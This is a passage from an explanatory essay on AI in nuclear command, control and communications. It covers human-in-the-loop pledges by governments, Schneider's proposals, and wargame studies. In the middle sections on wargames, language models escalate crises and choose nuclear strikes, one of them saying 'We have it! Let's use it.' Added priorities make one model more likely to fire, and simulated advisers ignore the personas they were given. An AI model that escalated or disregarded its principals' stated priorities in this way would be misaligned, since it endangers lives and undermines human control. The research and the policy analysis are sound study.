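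A country can also reduce its need for speed. In his 2025 article, Lin argued that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command system and doctrine. He counted applications that allow time for human review among the less risky ones. A country that is confident its submarines would survive a first strike can wait for better evidence, so three extra minutes matter less to it. Horowitz expects such countries to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea, might find automation more tempting.

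### What would Schneider change?

Schneider's proposals are mostly about the network rather than the AI. As in 2023, she favours spreading the network out, this time with more sensors, weapons platforms and processing centres as well as more paths between them. She told the podcast that this would strengthen deterrence and reduce accidents, but would be very expensive, require much more training and mean giving up some control.

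Control matters most at the command posts, which governments keep few so that a rogue officer or politician can't launch a weapon. More posts would make it harder for an enemy to cut off the forces, but would also mean trusting more people. Schneider suggests governments could keep the number small, harden each post against physical attack and hacking, and give it several ways to communicate, such as satellites and line-of-sight radio. Hardening costs less than building duplicates, but she calls it a "risky bet" because a government can't easily prove that its defences will hold.

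In Schneider's table, adding nodes to a network that nuclear and conventional forces share would lower the risk of inadvertent use but move the network into the cell with the highest risk of accidental use. To reach the most resilient cell, a military would also have to separate its nuclear and conventional missions. It would then either lose some of the shared data that make modern warning so good or pay for a second set of sensors. Schneider doesn't estimate the cost.

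Schneider also wants forces to be able to fall back on manual operation, and operators to learn where their systems are vulnerable. She believes training could remove much of the risk of inadvertent and accidental escalation. This seems optimistic given her own story from South Korea, where her colleague had only a few sensors to learn. Training could give today's officers the same knowledge only if someone understood how the whole network fits together. Schneider says that militaries check each weapon system for cyber weaknesses, but that it's unclear whose job it is to check how the weapon connects to everything else.

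## Are promises of human control over nuclear weapons enough?

Schneider proposes better networks and better training, while governments have mostly promised human control. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have centred on keeping a human in the loop. The promises sound alike, but they cover different parts of the process from warning to launch.

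### What have governments promised?

The Arms Control Association (2026), in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collected most of the official wording.

| Statement | What humans must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment in a conference paper |
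| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration, which the next restated in May 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation by two leaders |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Statement of policy in an act of Congress |
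| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Not legally binding |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament |

None of these is a treaty. Section 1638 is part of a statute, but Congress worded it as a policy that AI "should not compromise" human action, rather than as a ban.

It is less clear whether the 2023 American declaration on military AI includes a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The version the State Department unveiled at The Hague that February contained the nuclear wording of the 2022 commitment, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* (2023). The final version, from November 2023, appears to have no nuclear clause, and the Arms Control Association's list of American commitments omits the declaration.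 Yet the same group's issue brief, *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), still said the declaration included a recommendation on nuclear decisions.

The statements differ most over advice. Biden and Xi promised human control only of the decision, and section 1638 concerns carrying out a decision the president has already made. The two American promises of 2022 also cover actions critical to *informing* the decision. If software reported an attack, drafted three responses and recommended one, and the president picked it, that would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and section 1638. Whether it broke the 2022 promises would depend on how involved people were in the report and the options, and the nuclear powers have never agreed how much involvement is enough. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't help, because it concerns a person selecting and authorising a weapon's targets.

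SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) says the meanings of "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" are not very clear. Russia has cited this vagueness as a reason to keep such terms out of international agreements, although it told other governments in 2026 that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. China, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control in some form. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

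The UN General Assembly asked for more in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calling for human control and oversight of entire NC3 systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

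No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, but that doesn't mean they all reject human control. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, control and communications. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, calling it a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

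India, which had abstained, made a narrower promise two months later. According to the Arms Control Association, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Like the Biden–Xi statement, the promise covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

Schneider does not comment on any of these statements in her 2025 Politico interview or in her two papers on language models in wargames.

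### Who advises the president?

A president can hold sole launch authority and still depend on a machine to learn what is happening and what the options are. Schneider described a version of this problem to Hirsh for Politico. She had heard combatant commanders, the officers who run America's major military commands, ask for someone who could take wargame results and, in a crisis, "tell me what the solution is based on what the AI interpretation is". She fears that commanders under pressure will find it easier to accept an AI's suggestion than to challenge it.

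This is an anecdote, and Schneider didn't say how many commanders had asked or whether any of them had nuclear weapons in mind. But military leaders have described similar ambitions in public. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that analyses satellite imagery, announced in June 2025 that the Maven targeting system would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association. The commander was talking about interpreting large streams of data, which could mean anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

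Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but senior officials can waive the requirement, and Wolfsthal said the directive didn't yet apply specifically to nuclear weapons.

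To challenge a recommendation, a leader needs an independent reason to doubt it. Brzezinski had one during his false alarm because other warning systems had detected no launches. If a single AI system had filtered the evidence and written the options, asking it again would not have given him independent evidence. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds that commanders may receive AI-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. A president who rejected every option would have little chance of devising a better one in five minutes.

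### Would an AI adviser escalate?

Schneider and her colleagues have studied how language models behave when they play leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run an invented country. Some of the countries had conflicting goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers ran ten games with each of five models in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no incident.

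The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

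GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in only 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, but because each game involved hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per game in the scenario with no incident. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 times a game, and one of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it."

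"The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," Schneider told Hirsh, referring to the Cold War general notorious for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. The remark fits GPT-4-Base, but "always" overstates the study's results, since two of the five models never launched anything.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider also co-authored, compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The game was about a US–China crisis in which an AI-enabled weapon misfires. Each model played 80 games in the final comparison and wrote each team's discussion as well as its decisions.

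GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. But this count gives every action the same weight, and GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels or to let the AI weapon work fully automatically.

Instructions didn't reliably restrain the models either. The president's priorities in the game were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with each other. Whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a president who asked one of these models for a dove's view and then a hawk's might have received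 the same advice.

In *Why the Military Can’t Trust AI*, a 2024 Foreign Affairs article, Lamparth and Schneider wrote that the models' way of reaching decisions "did not convey the complexity of human decision-making". Lamparth told Hirsh that he saw no problem with AI searching satellite images for tanks, but that the problems began with strategic reasoning. This fits Schneider's support for AI in early warning.

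Schneider attributes the escalation to the models imitating what they have read. Scholars have written a great deal about how conflicts escalate and much less about wars that never broke out, though the Cuban Missile Crisis is one of the few exceptions. Rivera and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and Schneider told Hirsh that "we don't really know why". Imitation can't fully explain the escalation, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same texts, yet only GPT-4-Base launched nuclear weapons. The later training must also matter a great deal.

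### What have newer wargames found?

Companies have since replaced the models in those two studies, but the problem persists in better models. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play nuclear crises against one another in 21 match-ups. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Payne suspects that training on human feedback contributes to escalation, which fits poorly with the earlier results, where the model without such training was by far the most violent.

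Panda and Reddie object that these games show how language models behave and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use AI players to predict a human war. It doesn't answer Schneider's worry about advice, since a commander who asks a model what to do needs to know how the model behaves. Panda and Reddie also add to her explanation based on training texts, noting that to deter their enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

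Dustin League and William Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game cause the escalation instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

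League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Still, Rivera and colleagues gave their countries conflicting goals from the start, so goals could explain some of the earlier escalation too. That explanation would not be very reassuring, because governments in a real crisis have goals, and a commander who wants "the solution" will have to tell the model what counts as one.

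League and Dawson noticed another weakness when their AI players refought the Napoleonic Wars. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An AI adviser that repeats history would be least useful in a crisis without a close precedent, which a nuclear crisis may well be.

Escalation may also be fairly easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the no-incident scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. When asked to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, the model stopped using nuclear weapons and its score fell by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national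 security are premature.

In their study, they scored one model on escalation but did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Less escalation is not always safer. In a 2023 game at George Mason University, ChatGPT gave more cautious advice than the human team in a conflict between the United States and China. Jamil Jaffer, who directed the project, told Hirsh that ChatGPT found responses the humans had missed. But the people playing China saw this caution as weakness and attacked Taiwan.

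The size of the improvement is also a little worrying. Elbaum and Panter's changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can more than halve escalation, whoever writes the prompt has a lot of influence over the advice, and the president may never see that prompt.

### Would leaders give up the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would not hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. They have too much confidence in themselves, it contends, to surrender the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine against their own judgment. It adds that voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed doing so, and that authoritarian leaders dislike delegating to anyone. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of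 which involved nuclear decisions. It also points to section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement as existing barriers.

This argument is persuasive about a government deciding in peacetime to let AI launch its missiles. It is less persuasive about a crisis, because some of Schneider's teams turned to automation once they feared that hackers could cut off their forces. The legal barriers are also weaker than the essay suggests. Section 1638 only states a policy, and a later president could abandon the Biden–Xi affirmation. In 2023, members of Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have mandated human oversight.

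A leader can also become dependent on AI advice without giving up any authority. The essay describes a president whose judgment conflicts with the machine's, but a president who has never rehearsed the decision and has five minutes to make it may not have formed a judgment. The essay also warns that AI could mislead leaders through deception and error, so its position is closer to Schneider's than its title suggests.

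### Could governments promise something better?

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that states cannot easily verify each other's promises of human control. They would prefer that governments agree on a maximum risk, as regulators do for nuclear power stations, and then work out whether each system meets it. Their example of a limit is a 1 in 10 million chance of accidental launch per year.

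The calculation multiplies the annual chance of a false warning by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that software produces a serious false warning once in ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, officers then fail to catch it 1 time in 100, and the president launches on it 1 time in 10. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million. If officers come to trust the software and miss 1 false warning in 10, the risk rises to 1 in a million, ten times the limit, even though the same people are still in the loop.

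Real figures would be much harder to find. Nobody knows how often officers would believe a false warning during a real crisis, and the safeguards might fail together if they relied on the same data. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, but think trying to would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The Arms Control Association's 2024 brief suggests that governments change the systems themselves, by keeping early warning separate from the systems that authorise a launch and requiring a person to carry information from one to the other. A software error could then no longer lead directly to a launch order, though the person might still believe the faulty information.
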